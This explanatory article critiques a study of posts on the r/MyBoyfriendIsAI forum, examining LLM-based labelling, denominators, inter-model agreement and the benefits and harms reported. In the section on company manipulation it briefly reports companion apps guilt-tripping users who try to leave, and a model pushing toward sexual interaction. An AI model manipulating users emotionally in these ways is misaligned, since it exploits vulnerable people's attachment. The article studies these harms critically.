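# Benefits and harms of AI companionship reported in the "My Boyfriend is AI" study

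## The study and how it turned forum posts into percentages

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person treats as a partner or friend, whether or not its maker built it for that. Some people use products sold for the purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and others form the same kind of attachment to a general assistant like ChatGPT. Some studies of the effects have found less loneliness, while others have found dependence and withdrawal from other people.

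In *My Boyfriend is AI* (September 2025), Pataranutaporn, Karny and four colleagues analysed 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss relationships with AI. They wanted evidence from a community that had formed by itself, because knowledge of the subject came mainly from anecdotes and controlled laboratory studies. To produce the paper's figures on wellbeing, a language model sorted the posts into categories. For example, it classified 25.4% of posts as reporting a clear net benefit and 3.0% as reporting a clear net harm.

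Five of the six authors belong to the MIT Media Lab, and Auren Liu to Harvard-MIT Health Sciences and Technology. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *My Boyfriend is AI*, lists the first author, Pat Pataranutaporn, as an assistant professor, Pattie Maes as a professor and the other four as graduate students. Williams's MIT Technology Review article, *It’s surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*, quotes one of those students, Constanze Albrecht: "People don't set out to have emotional relationships with these chatbots." Albrecht added that the same thing could happen to anyone who uses the systems normally. In May 2026 Albrecht, who studied psychology and engineering, discussed the paper again on Laurie Segall's podcast *Mostly Human*. In the transcript, StationLM's *My AI Boyfriend* (2026), Albrecht calls the unintended start of these relationships the work's most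 interesting insight.

The paper is a preprint. Williams reported that it was under peer review, and its template is labeled CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference held in Barcelona in April 2026. However, it is not among the work the MIT Media Lab announced as accepted there, and the publication list of the lab's Cyborg Psychology group, which includes work from 2026, gives no journal or conference for it. There is thus no sign of a reviewed version with different figures.

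### The forum and its rules

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI opened in December 2024 as a place to "ask, share, and post experiences" about AI relationships. Despite the name, it also welcomes people with AI girlfriends and non-binary companions. It admits adults only and forbids AI personas that look like minors. Members may not debate whether AI is sentient, and some material needs a content warning. Outside a few designated threads, at least 95% of a post must be human-written.

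The forum's 95% rule helps researchers because it means the posts are mostly people's own words, not their chatbots' output. The ban on sentience debates probably makes it harder to study one of the paper's categories, reality dissociation, which covers posts that seem to show confusion about what is real. A member who has come to believe that a companion is conscious has a reason not to argue the point on this forum.

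The forum is supportive by design. Its moderators speak of "exploration without judgment", and Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that its openness to positive accounts may tilt the material toward favourable portrayals. Consistent with this supportive tone, they found that 28.5% of posts sought validation from the community and 18.6% offered help to others, while 1.9% warned about risks. The researchers also had a stance, writing that they aimed to understand and destigmatise AI companionship rather than treat it as a pathology.

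### From posts to labels

The researchers collected the 1,506 posts through Reddit's official programming interface, which limited them to top-ranked posts. The posts run from December 2024, the forum's first month, to August 2025. The paper variously calls them top-ranked, most viewed and most engaged-with, but doesn't specify which of Reddit's orderings produced the list. Some are moderators' invitations to weekly picture threads rather than personal stories, and these may reveal nothing about anyone's relationship.

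To get a first overview, the team grouped the posts into six themes using an embedding model, which is software that converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The themes were couple pictures (19.85% of posts), relationships with ChatGPT (18.33%), dating and romance (17.00%), coping with model updates and loss (16.73%), introductions of partners (16.47%) and community support (11.62%).

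The figures on benefits and harms come from a separate step, for which the researchers wrote 19 classifiers. Each classifier is a set of written instructions for a language model to assign a post to one or more categories. The researchers did not train a special-purpose statistical model. For each post, a program sent Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the title and body, the instructions for each dimension, and a required format for the answer. If a technical error occurred, the program tried again, up to three times.

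The request did not include pictures or the replies under a post. The missing pictures matter most for the largest theme, couple pictures, where Claude had only the accompanying words. A worried reply under a cheerful post did not affect the label.

Some classifiers, such as the one for relationship stage, are single-choice, meaning Claude had to pick one category. Others, such as the one for potential harms, are multiple-choice, so a post could receive several labels. For example, a post about someone who panics at the thought of losing a companion and has also stopped dating can count under both emotional dependence and withdrawal from human relationships.

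A multiple-choice classifier can give one post several labels, so its percentages may overlap and cannot be added up. For example, among the labels for how users describe their companion's personality, "romantic and loving" and "understanding and empathetic" each have 13.3%. Based on the paper's figures, the share of posts with at least one of these two labels could be anywhere from 13.3%, if the same posts received both, to 26.6%, if no post did. The counts for all the personality labels add up to 1,818, or 120.7% of the 1,506 posts.

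How Claude sorted posts into categories depends on the exact wording of its instructions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the full prompts are in an appendix, but the preprint ends at its reference list. Outsiders therefore can't check, for example, how much distress over a lost companion a post had to show to count as emotional dependence rather than ordinary grief. The researchers planned to publish the anonymised posts once a venue accepted the paper.

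The methods section lists 19 dimensions that the classifiers cover, from emotional tone to overall risk. The list has no separate entry for two of the paper's most quoted results, how the relationship began and net life impact (the overall judgment of whether a companion helped, harmed or did both). The researchers confirm in the results that net life impact came from one of their classifiers. They may have included such questions under broader headings like "usage patterns", but this is a guess without the prompts.

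### Two denominators

Most posts do not address most questions. For example, someone who shares a picture of an anniversary dinner may write nothing about how the relationship started. Each classifier therefore has its own set of relevant posts, those to which Claude found the question applicable, and these sets vary greatly in size.

| Question | Relevant posts | Share of all 1,506 |
| --- | --- | --- |
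| Effect on human relationships | about 137 | 9.1% |
| How the relationship began | about 250 | 16.7% |
| Future intentions | 455 | 30.2% |
| Net life impact | about 460 | 30.7% |
| Stage of the relationship | 662 | 44.0% |
| Degree of anthropomorphism | 1,229 | 81.6% |
| Harms | about 1,355 | 90.0% |

The same result can look small or large depending on which total it is a share of. For example, 10.2% of all posts described an unintended start to the relationship and 6.5% described a deliberate one, so only 16.7% said how it began. Among those posts, about 61% described an unintended start (10.2 divided by 16.7). The 10.2% figure is low mainly because five posts in six did not mention how the relationship began, so it does not show that unintended starts are rare.

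If 61% of the relevant posts describe an unintended start, about 39% describe a deliberate one, so a fair number of these people did set out to have a relationship, or at least to ease loneliness or find support. Albrecht's remark to MIT Technology Review, which suggests otherwise, goes too far. Albrecht may well be right that this could happen to anyone, but a forum for people who already have AI companions cannot show how often it happens to other people.

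Relationships that started unintentionally account for 10.2% of posts. Starts from productivity use make up 6.6%, and entertainment (1.8%) and curiosity (1.5%) account for most of the rest. On the podcast, according to StationLM's transcript, Segall said that over 10% of people developed feelings by accident while using AI for productivity. This wording attributes all unintended starts to productivity and presents a share of posts as a share of people.

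The paper's percentages are sometimes shares of all 1,506 posts even where the wording suggests a smaller group. For example, it reports that 25.8% "among users expressing future intentions" plan to continue with their companion, which reads like a share of the 455 relevant posts. But the four answers reported for this question sum to 30.0%, almost exactly the share of all posts that were relevant, so the 25.8% must be a share of all posts. Among the relevant posts, the figure is about 85%. The same check can be used for any single-choice result, because if the categories sum to roughly the share of relevant posts, the denominator is all posts.

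Which posts count as relevant also depends on the question. Posts that don't mention the start of the relationship are left out of the relevant set for that question. For harms, posts that mention none are still relevant and are counted as "no harm mentioned". They make up 71.0% of all posts, which is why the relevant set for harms is so large. Dividing by relevant posts instead of all posts therefore changes the percentages a lot for the start of the relationship but hardly at all for harms.

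Neither denominator counts people, so a member who wrote ten popular posts is counted ten times and one who only reads is left out. The data files held a pseudonymous user ID for each post, so the researchers could have counted the distinct authors, but the paper doesn't report that number. It also often refers to "users" when it gives a percentage of posts. Press and podcast summaries have added more confusion. For example, the summary attached to StationLM's transcript describes an analysis of 27,000 Reddit posts, but 27,000 is the number of members.

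### How closely a second model agreed

Pataranutaporn and colleagues justify using one language model for all the labelling by citing earlier studies that did the same. They also repeated the task with GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, and compared the two sets of labels. The average Spearman correlation was 0.516 for single-choice classifiers, and the average Jaccard similarity was 0.506 for multiple-choice classifiers. The researchers call both results moderate.

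Spearman's correlation compares orderings. It replaces each model's answers with ranks and measures how closely the two sets of ranks move together, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (the same order). When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of posts and d is the difference between the two ranks of a post. Suppose that both models rank four posts by risk and differ only in swapping the two lowest. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares sum to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In the actual data hundreds of posts share a handful of categories, so there are many ties. The usual remedy is to give tied posts the average of their ranks and correlate those.

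Spearman's correlation is a slightly odd choice for checking labels. If GPT-5-nano had put every post exactly one risk level higher than Claude did, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though none of their labels matched. The measure also needs ordered categories, such as levels of risk. Emotional tone, which the researchers name as a single-choice variable, has no obvious order, and they do not explain how they turned such categories into ranks. Reporting how often the two models chose the same category would have been more informative, ideally with a correction for matches that occur by chance.

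Jaccard similarity is simpler. It takes the labels that both models assigned to a post and divides their number by the number of labels that at least one of them assigned:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one model assigns dependence and avoidance to a post and the other assigns only dependence, they share one label out of two, so the score is 1/2. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. An average of 0.506 could mean that the models' labels overlapped by about half on nearly every post, as in this example, or that they were identical on about half of the posts and had nothing in common on the rest.

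Both published scores are averages over many classifiers. The paper gives no separate score for harms, benefits or net life impact, so agreement on any of these might be well above 0.5 or well below it. Even a separate score for harms could be misleading, because most posts mention none. If "no harm mentioned" counts as a label, two models can score well by agreeing on those easy posts while disagreeing about which of the others show dependence.

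The scores also don't measure accuracy. GPT-5-nano is a much smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the disagreement may come from its errors and not Claude's. The two models can also agree because they misread a joke or role-play in the same way. Researchers normally check accuracy by having people label a sample of the posts by hand and comparing the results. Human researchers did review the names and summaries that Claude produced for the six themes, but the paper reports no comparison with human coding for the classifiers, which produced every percentage on benefits and harms.

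## The benefits and harms the study reported

In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' figures, benefit labels are more than twice as common as harm labels, but the most common benefit label applies to only about one post in eight. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type | Category | Share of all 1,506 posts | Approximate posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | Reduced loneliness | 12.2% | 184 |
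| Benefit | Always-available support | 11.9% | 179 |
| Benefit | Safe space for feelings | 9.9% | 149 |
| Benefit | Better mental health | 6.2% | 93 |
| Benefit | Better self-understanding | 6.0% | 90 |
| Benefit | No judgment | 5.0% | 75 |
| Benefit | Help through a crisis | 4.2% | 63 |
| Harm | Emotional dependence | 9.5% | 143 |
| Harm | Reality dissociation | 4.6% | 69 |
| Harm | Withdrawal from human relationships | 4.3% | 65 |
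| Harm | Manipulation by companies | 2.3% | 35 |
| Harm | Damaged ties with family and friends | 2.1% | 32 |
| Harm | Suicidal ideation | 1.7% | 26 |

The category names and the posts quoted in the paper are the best guide to what each category covers. However, the paper quotes these posts as illustrations and doesn't list the labels Claude gave each one.

### What users said they gained

Reduced loneliness presumably covers any post whose author feels less alone because of the companion. Not every member was lonely to begin with, and one wrote "I'm not lonely" and listed a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job. Another, who had "felt so alone for years", was still desperate for understanding from other people despite having a companion, and wanted to hear that loving an AI was okay. A third couldn't tell family, friends or colleagues about the relationship and felt distant from their own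 life. So a companion can ease loneliness, but having to hide the relationship can make a person feel more cut off.

Always-available support means the companion answers at any hour, which friends and therapists can't do. However, it is available only while the company keeps the model running and the user can pay. One user who lost access for a week found it "crushing". Another had applied for 13-hour work shifts to afford a subscription that would bring a companion back. This benefit is closely tied to the study's most common harm, because users who value constant availability can suffer badly when it fails.

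Two other categories, a safe space for feelings and no judgment, are hard to tell apart. The first seems to cover what users feel able to express, and the second how the companion responds. A user who had buried emotions for four years wrote of the companion, "He managed to get me to start showing my emotions". This fits the first category and possibly the second.

The most detailed account of a benefit comes from a user with borderline personality disorder, a condition that makes emotions hard to regulate. When talking with people, this user constantly looks for signs of threat or insult. Therapy taught the user to counter such thoughts, but doing so is exhausting. With the companion the thoughts stop, and the user gains "Energy I can then invest into talking more to my human friends." The user also says they could live without the companion. The post is good evidence that a companion doesn't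 have to draw a person away from others, at least as this user sees it. It would fit under both better mental health and no judgment.

Better self-understanding is a vaguer category. The closest example may be a married user who explores with an AI companion subjects they never dared to raise with their husband, and who says this achieved more than many years of therapeutic work. In the more specific category of help through a crisis, one user wrote "She pulled me back" about a companion who had helped when the user might otherwise have destroyed everything that mattered. Like all the benefits in the table, these are users' own explanations of why their lives improved.

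### Emotional dependence, love and grief

Most posts (71.0%) mentioned no harm. Since the harms classifier was relevant to 90.0% of posts, about 19.0%, or 286 posts, must have mentioned at least one. Emotional dependence appeared in half of these. The percentages for the six harms in the table add up to 24.5%, so some posts mentioned more than one.

One category in "My Boyfriend is AI" is "emotional dependency and addiction". Judging by the quoted posts, it covers attachment so strong that users describe its loss or interruption as hard to bear. The clearest example is a user who felt panic at the thought of losing a companion and added, "Some might call this emotional dependency (maybe it is), but I don't care."

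Someone can love an AI without depending on it. The member who was not lonely also professed love for an AI, but showed no sign of being unable to cope without it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* similarly distinguishes familiarity and affection, which can make people want to return to a conversation, from dependence, which concerns how strongly they rely on it to manage distress and whether they keep control over their use.

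Grief is harder to separate from dependence because both involve pain at a loss, but people also grieve for friends they never depended on. Many of the posts about loss concern OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, after which some users no longer recognised their companions. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) also reports grief among users after updates to a companion's personality. In the "My Boyfriend is AI" study, the theme of coping with model updates and loss contains about 252 posts, but only 143 posts in the whole sample have the dependence label, so at least 109 posts in that theme don't have it. Some of these are technical comparisons or advice on backups, not expressions of grief.

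One quoted post shows how difficult it can be to distinguish therapeutic use from dependence. The user wrote that a companion had helped more than any therapist, counsellor or psychologist, and was setting up a mental health journal with it. When the companion became unavailable, the user "felt like a good friend had died". Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote the post at length as an example of therapeutic use, and later repeat the sentence about the friend's death to illustrate dependence. There they describe grief from "permanent separation", but the longer quotation shows that the user got the companion back.

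Both readings are reasonable, and a classifier that allows several labels could record both. The comparison with a friend's death is weak evidence of dependence, because grief at such a loss is normal. The words "I need him" at the end of the longer quotation are stronger evidence. The same user denies that the relationship is unhealthy, saying the companion will never be abusive, cheat or take money.

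Researchers also disagree about how to interpret this kind of distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* discusses a study of Replika users after the company removed erotic role-play from the app. It compares their grief, anger and distress to withdrawal symptoms, but accepts that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. According to a forum summary, a newer MIT Media Lab paper, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, covers posts from five communities, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Its central finding is that distress depends less on the technical change than on how the user interprets it. This sounds more like grief than withdrawal, because someone who simply craved the activity would probably care less about whether the companion had died or still existed somewhere else.

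### Is dependence an addiction, or even a harm?

The study's label combines dependence with addiction, but the two are different. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough to count as addiction. Dolan (2026) makes these distinctions in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, which reports on a review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The clinical psychologist Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors reviewed 12 original studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that the studies showed personally meaningful bonds but did not demonstrate a distinct behavioural addiction or true attachment in the psychological sense.

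In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. The user who panicked at the thought of losing a companion shows distress at separation. The user with borderline personality disorder comes closer to using the companion as a secure base, since it makes it easier to go and talk to friends. No quoted post clearly shows all four features, and nothing in the paper suggests that the classifier looked for them.

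Dolan reports that the records of the review's original database search were lost, so the authors had to reconstruct their set of studies, which is not exhaustive. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. The review's conclusion is about what researchers have shown so far, so it doesn't rule out that some people are addicted. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official clinical diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, although many researchers use the language of addiction.

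UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they were. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found users who couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, and saw their work or studies suffer. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, by contrast, only 0.7% of posts expressed an intention to reduce use or quit, so failed attempts to stop are unlikely to explain most of the 143 dependence labels. But someone can be addicted without wanting to quit, and the user who sought 13-hour shifts may have been giving up a lot for the companion.

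Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, commenting on the forum study for MIT Technology Review, asked whether emotional dependence is itself a harm. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues had studied mental health harms that arise from dependence on Replika. Dependence without such effects is a harder case. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes dependence as unhealthy when it detracts from users' other relationships and interests. The quoted words of the user who panicked don't mention either, so it is unclear whether that user's dependence was unhealthy by this standard.

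Pataranutaporn and colleagues effectively answer yes to Laestadius's question, since their classifier counts dependence as a harm whatever its consequences. Dependence may be better understood as a vulnerability. Users may feel no worse for it until the company changes the model, raises the price or closes the service, and by then they have little control over what happens.

Some users worry that companies will take advantage of this. The category for manipulation by companies appears to combine things users say have happened with things they fear. One user said a model had begun to push for flirting and sexual interaction. Another, worried about the future, asked, "Will they end up incorporating advertisements into their responses?" An audit described by Harvard D3 supports the general concern. It found that all five of the major companion platforms examined used emotionally manipulative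 tactics when users signalled that they were about to leave, such as making them feel guilty. That audit covered companion apps, while the forum's members mostly write about ChatGPT, so it doesn't confirm their particular complaints.

### Reality dissociation

The researchers say that some users whose posts showed reality dissociation, or confusion about what is real, created elaborate fantasy scenarios, but they don't quote a post as an example of this. The term is a little misleading, because clinicians normally use "dissociation" for a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings, or for gaps in memory.

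Fantasy alone can't be enough for a post to get the dissociation label, because a separate classifier found that 42.2% of posts showed moderate to high anthropomorphism with a strong suspension of disbelief, about nine times the share with that label. Another 7.5% showed conscious role-play. Only 1.3% treated the companion as fully human, a smaller share than got the label, so it must also cover confusion that stops short of this.

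Two users quoted in the study are deeply involved with their companions but don't seem confused about what the companions are. One regularly asks a companion about the code and probabilities behind its answers and writes that "The transparency keeps me grounded". The same user says this openness has strengthened their romantic feelings. Another, who wears rings for two companions, calls the marriage "a little ChatGPT roleplay wedding".

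A harder case is the user who proposed to a companion, which refused, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The user kept courting it until it relented. The user may have enjoyed developing this story with the chatbot, or may have believed that the companion had a will of its own and had changed its mind. The quoted passage doesn't show which, and Claude had to make such judgments from a single post.

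The dissociation label also does not show whether a user was ill. Determining that would require a clinical assessment, so the 69 posts with the label cannot be counted as cases of psychosis. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) discusses clinical observations suggesting that intensive chatbot use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms.

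### Withdrawal and relationships with other people

What the study calls avoidance of real relationships can take different forms. One user compared choosing an AI over men to choosing filet mignon over an old gas station hotdog, and concluded, "I choose the robot". Another has withdrawn from dating but still spends time with friends. This user is no longer attracted to people in real life and doesn't think love is worth the risk of being hurt. The researchers attribute this lack of interest to bad past experiences, so the companion may not have caused it.

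Related figures from other classifiers are smaller. About 1.1% of posts (17) explicitly reported replacing human relationships with AI companions, and about 0.4% (6) expressed a long-term preference for AI over human relationships. Someone can avoid dating without having replaced an existing relationship or planning to prefer AI permanently. Even among posts that discussed the future, only about 1.3% expressed a long-term preference for AI.

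In the detailed results, 72.1% of posts came from people who were single or didn't mention a human partner. In their overview, Pataranutaporn and colleagues instead state that 72.1% of users are single. But the group would include a married user who posted a picture of a companion without mentioning the marriage, so the figure can't establish that most members are single or that companions have kept them single. Another 4.1% of posts described using a companion with a human partner's knowledge, and 0.7% described keeping it secret from one.

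The most direct evidence on how companions affect users' relationships with other people comes from the 9.1% of posts that discussed this. Improvement appeared in about 34% of these posts (3.1% of all posts), damage in about 22% (2.0%), and neutral or mixed effects in about 44% (4.0%). Improvement was somewhat more common than damage, but only by about 17 posts.

Damage to relationships can also come from other people's reactions. One user told the people closest to them about the companion and later wrote, "Instead of support, I felt judgment." Another user's boyfriend became uncomfortable with the companion, and the user felt torn between the two. The family's disapproval caused much of the damage in the first case, but in the second the companion was competing with a partner. A label for damaged relationships doesn't separate these causes, although they call for different responses.

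### Suicidal thoughts and the risk ratings

About 26 posts mentioned suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life rather than plans or attempts. This figure doesn't show that the companions caused these thoughts, though readers might assume so because the paper lists suicidal ideation among harms and its introduction refers to a teenager who died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot.

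In their discussion of the most severe risks, the researchers quote a post by a user who uses a companion for "suicide & self harm prevention". The user had previously confided in people, been abandoned by them, and then attempted suicide. By the user's account, rejection by people contributed to the crisis and the companion offered protection. The post could reasonably count both as a mention of suicidal ideation and as a report of help through a crisis.

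There is still good reason to think the situation is dangerous. The researchers are concerned that the companion has taken the place of crisis intervention, and the user sees no one else to turn to. A person can be at high risk and also find a companion helpful. The 26 posts may include others like this one, as well as posts by people whose companions made matters worse, and the percentage doesn't show how many there are of each.

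A separate classifier used Claude to rate overall risk and was relevant to 77.6% of posts. It rated 26.8% of all posts as low risk with healthy boundaries and 17.1% as low to medium risk, where users knew of problems but struggled to deal with them. It rated 4.4% as medium risk and 1.9%, about 29 posts, as medium to high risk with clear signs of harm. These four levels add up to 50.2%, which is 27.4 percentage points short of 77.6%, and the paper's text doesn't explain the gap. The ratings are a language model's judgments of short texts, made without other information about the person, although the researchers call them an "objective risk assessment".

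### Net life impact

The study's most favourable result concerns net life impact. Claude classified 25.4% of posts as showing a clear net benefit, 3.0% as showing a clear net harm and 2.4% as showing a mixture. Among the 30.7% of posts with enough information to judge, the shares are about 83%, 10% and 8%. These percentages count posts, so they don't measure the share of people who benefited or were harmed.

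In one quoted example, a user credited a companion with "huge help" during a year of progress and was marking a week of steadily cutting down on alcohol. In the much milder example of a mixed effect, a user who loved a companion had begun to find its sweet words predictable and clichéd. In the example of net harm, the user had felt ashamed and empty from the start, partly because they could not hug the companion.

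Many posts that mentioned a harm were not judged harmful overall. About 143 posts had the dependence label, but only about 81 in total were judged to show net harm or a mixed effect. At least 62 posts with signs of dependence must therefore have been judged beneficial on balance or have said too little for a judgment. The answer to Laestadius's question decides whether dozens of posts describe people harmed by their companions.

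Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship is "neither universally beneficial nor harmful", and that its effects depend on factors including individual vulnerabilities, the platform and how people use it. A few sincere accounts on each side are enough to support the first claim. The second is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare outcomes between different kinds of users or patterns of use. The researchers also write that the risks are concentrated among vulnerable people, although they had no demographic data and usually knew of a person's vulnerability only if the post mentioned it.

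## How the percentages should be read

Claude gave the label for emotional dependence to 9.5% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected. It is tempting to conclude that 9.5% of people with AI companions are dependent on them, but that conclusion needs four assumptions:

- each post represents one person writing about their own companion;
- people who don't mention dependence aren't dependent;
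- the posts are typical of what people with AI companions experience;
- Claude labelled the posts correctly.

None of these is safe, and they don't all fail in the same direction.

### Posts and people

About 143 of the 1,506 posts (9.5%) have the dependence label, but nobody outside the research team knows how many people wrote them. The share of people who described dependence could therefore be higher or lower than 9.5%. For example, if 1,000 people wrote the 1,506 posts, that share would be 14.3% if a different person wrote each of the 143 labeled posts, but 6% if 60 people wrote them all.

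Data from other forums suggest that repeat posting may not distort the larger figures much. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts about romantic relationships with AI, written by 2,817 people. About 91% of these people wrote only one of the posts, although one person wrote 80. However, the study's filters kept only about one in 400 downloaded posts, so many of the people who appeared once had probably posted other things too. Repeat posting also affects rare labels more. If one person wrote five of the 26 posts that mention suicidal ideation, that person would account for almost a fifth of the figure.

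A post on a companion forum may not be about the writer's own companion. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used three language models to code 5,504 posts from eight companion communities, and generally took the answer that at least two of them gave. Only 45% of the posts were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though search terms such as "my Replika" and "soulmate" made such posts more likely to be included. The models agreed only moderately on this question (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so the 45% is approximate.

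The share on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is probably higher, because most of the posts Fabes studied came from forums about particular apps, where many people go for technical help. Only 424 came from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and a small similar forum, which Fabes combined, and Fabes doesn't report a separate result for these posts.

### Silence about harm

Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their overview that 71.0% "report no negative effects". These posts didn't mention any, but the users hadn't been asked about them. A member who shares a couple picture or explains how to back up a chat may have serious problems with a companion and no reason to bring them up in that post. In Fabes's data, the writer expressed no emotion in 85% of posts about bots in general and 33% of posts about their own bot.

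The estimate that 19.0% of posts mention a harm is also uncertain, because Claude may have given some posts both "no harm mentioned" and a harm label. If it did, the true figure is higher, up to 24.5%, the sum of the percentages for the six harm labels.

The percentages undercount benefits as well as harms, because users don't mention everything they experience. For example, 12.2% of posts mention reduced loneliness, but some of the other posts may also have come from people who felt less lonely. The ratio of benefits to harms would still be informative if users were equally willing to mention both, but they probably aren't on a forum where people come for support and validation.

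One approach is to count only posts with enough detail to judge. Of the roughly 460 such posts on net life impact, 83% describe a clear benefit. Excluding the other posts makes the sample more selective, because people who write about how a companion changed their life are likely to be those whose lives changed most.

### Who and what is missing

The researchers acknowledge that top-ranked posts may overrepresent popular or sensational experiences and underrepresent mundane or ambivalent ones. Among posts with enough information to assess net impact, Claude classified only 8% as showing a mixed effect. By contrast, 26% of the 970 posts in Fabes's data that were mainly about the writer's own relationship expressed both positive and negative emotion. Someone can express mixed feelings in a post without the relationship having a mixed effect on their life, but the gap suggests that ambivalence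 may be more common than the net-impact figures imply.

The forum welcomes favourable accounts, which probably raises the benefit figures and lowers the harm figures. Readers' votes may strengthen this effect, since members who want acceptance for their relationships have a reason to vote for happy stories. However, posts about grief or panic can also attract sympathetic votes, so the ranking doesn't necessarily hide every kind of harm.

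The sample also excludes people who have left the forum. Some may have quit because a companion hurt them, which would make the 3.0% figure for net harm too low. Others may have just lost interest. Their absence would leave a larger share of strongly attached users in the sample, making the dependence figure too high as an estimate for everyone who has tried an AI companion. People who use a companion but never join a forum about it are missing as well. They are probably less invested on average, so they may benefit less and be harmed less.

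The timing probably raises the dependence figure further, because the sample ends with the distress over the replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025. The replacement also brought in new members, including one who found the forum through a hateful post elsewhere on Reddit during the rollout and was "SO shocked (and relieved)" to see similar people. A sample from a calmer period would probably contain less distress, though perhaps also fewer posts defending companions by describing how much they had helped. Chang and colleagues found that such discussions change over time. Between 2017 and 2025, the odds that a romantic post was mainly an affectionate account fell by about 30% a year, while the odds that it was mainly about a platform's rules rose by about 36% a year.

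Their results also suggest that r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is unusually positive. In the 24 forums they studied, which did not include it, only 200 posts (6.07%) were mainly positive accounts of intimacy. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, Claude classified 25.4% of posts as showing a clear net benefit. The rest of the posts in the 24 forums were about technical problems (31%), platform rules (26%), risky or unwanted behaviour by bots (20%), and users' own behaviour and its consequences (17%).

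But these two percentages measure different things. Chang and colleagues' software gave each post a single topic, so a loving post about a technical problem counted as technical. One user quoted under that heading, who wanted to make a Replika "wife" more lifelike, wrote that "she has my heart". Claude might well have labelled the same post as a net benefit. About 94% of Chang and colleagues' posts also came from forums for Replika and Character.AI, while members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI mostly discuss ChatGPT. Public discussion of AI romance seems to be less positive elsewhere, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the forum.

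Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that Reddit has an advantage over surveys because its pseudonyms encourage people to be candid about a stigmatised subject. This is plausible, and Fabes offers some support for it. Users who only wanted to defend their relationships would have a reason to hide their doubts, yet mixed feelings were most common in posts about the relationship itself. Candour makes the individual accounts more believable, but the people who wrote them may still not be typical.

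### When the labels are wrong

Even with a perfect sample, labelling errors could change the results. Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Its sensitivity is the share of posts with a feature, such as a mention of suicidal ideation, that it labels correctly. Its specificity is the share of posts without the feature that it correctly leaves unlabelled. Together they determine the share that researchers observe:

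observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first part of the sum comes from correct labels and the second from false alarms. To recover the true share, one can rearrange the formula:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since the 1970s. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judgments by language models.

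Nobody has published the sensitivity or specificity of Claude's labels in the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI study, so any values are assumptions. If sensitivity were 90% and specificity 99%, which would be a good result, the true share of posts mentioning suicidal ideation would be (0.017 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.007 / 0.89, or about 0.8%. That is about 12 posts, of which Claude would have correctly labelled 11, while wrongly labelling another 15.

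| Label | Observed share | True share at 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | Share of labels that would be wrong in that case | True share at 50% sensitivity, 100% specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal ideation | 1.7% | 0.8% | 58% | 3.4% |
| Reality dissociation | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21% | 9.2% |
| Emotional dependence | 9.5% | 9.6% | 10% | 19.0% |
| Clear net benefit | 25.4% | 27.4% | 3% | 50.8% |

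Correcting for a 1% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate cuts the figure for suicidal ideation by more than half but barely changes the one for dependence. False alarms come from posts without the feature, which are nearly all posts when the feature is rare. Lee and colleagues show that errors inflate low shares and deflate high ones. At these rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9.1%, which is close to the figure for dependence.

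A false-alarm rate of 1.7% could produce the entire suicidal ideation figure even if there were no real cases. The true number isn't zero, since the researchers quote a user who relied on a companion for suicide prevention. The figure could also be too low. If Claude raised no false alarms but missed half of the real mentions, the true share would be 3.4%, or about 51 posts.

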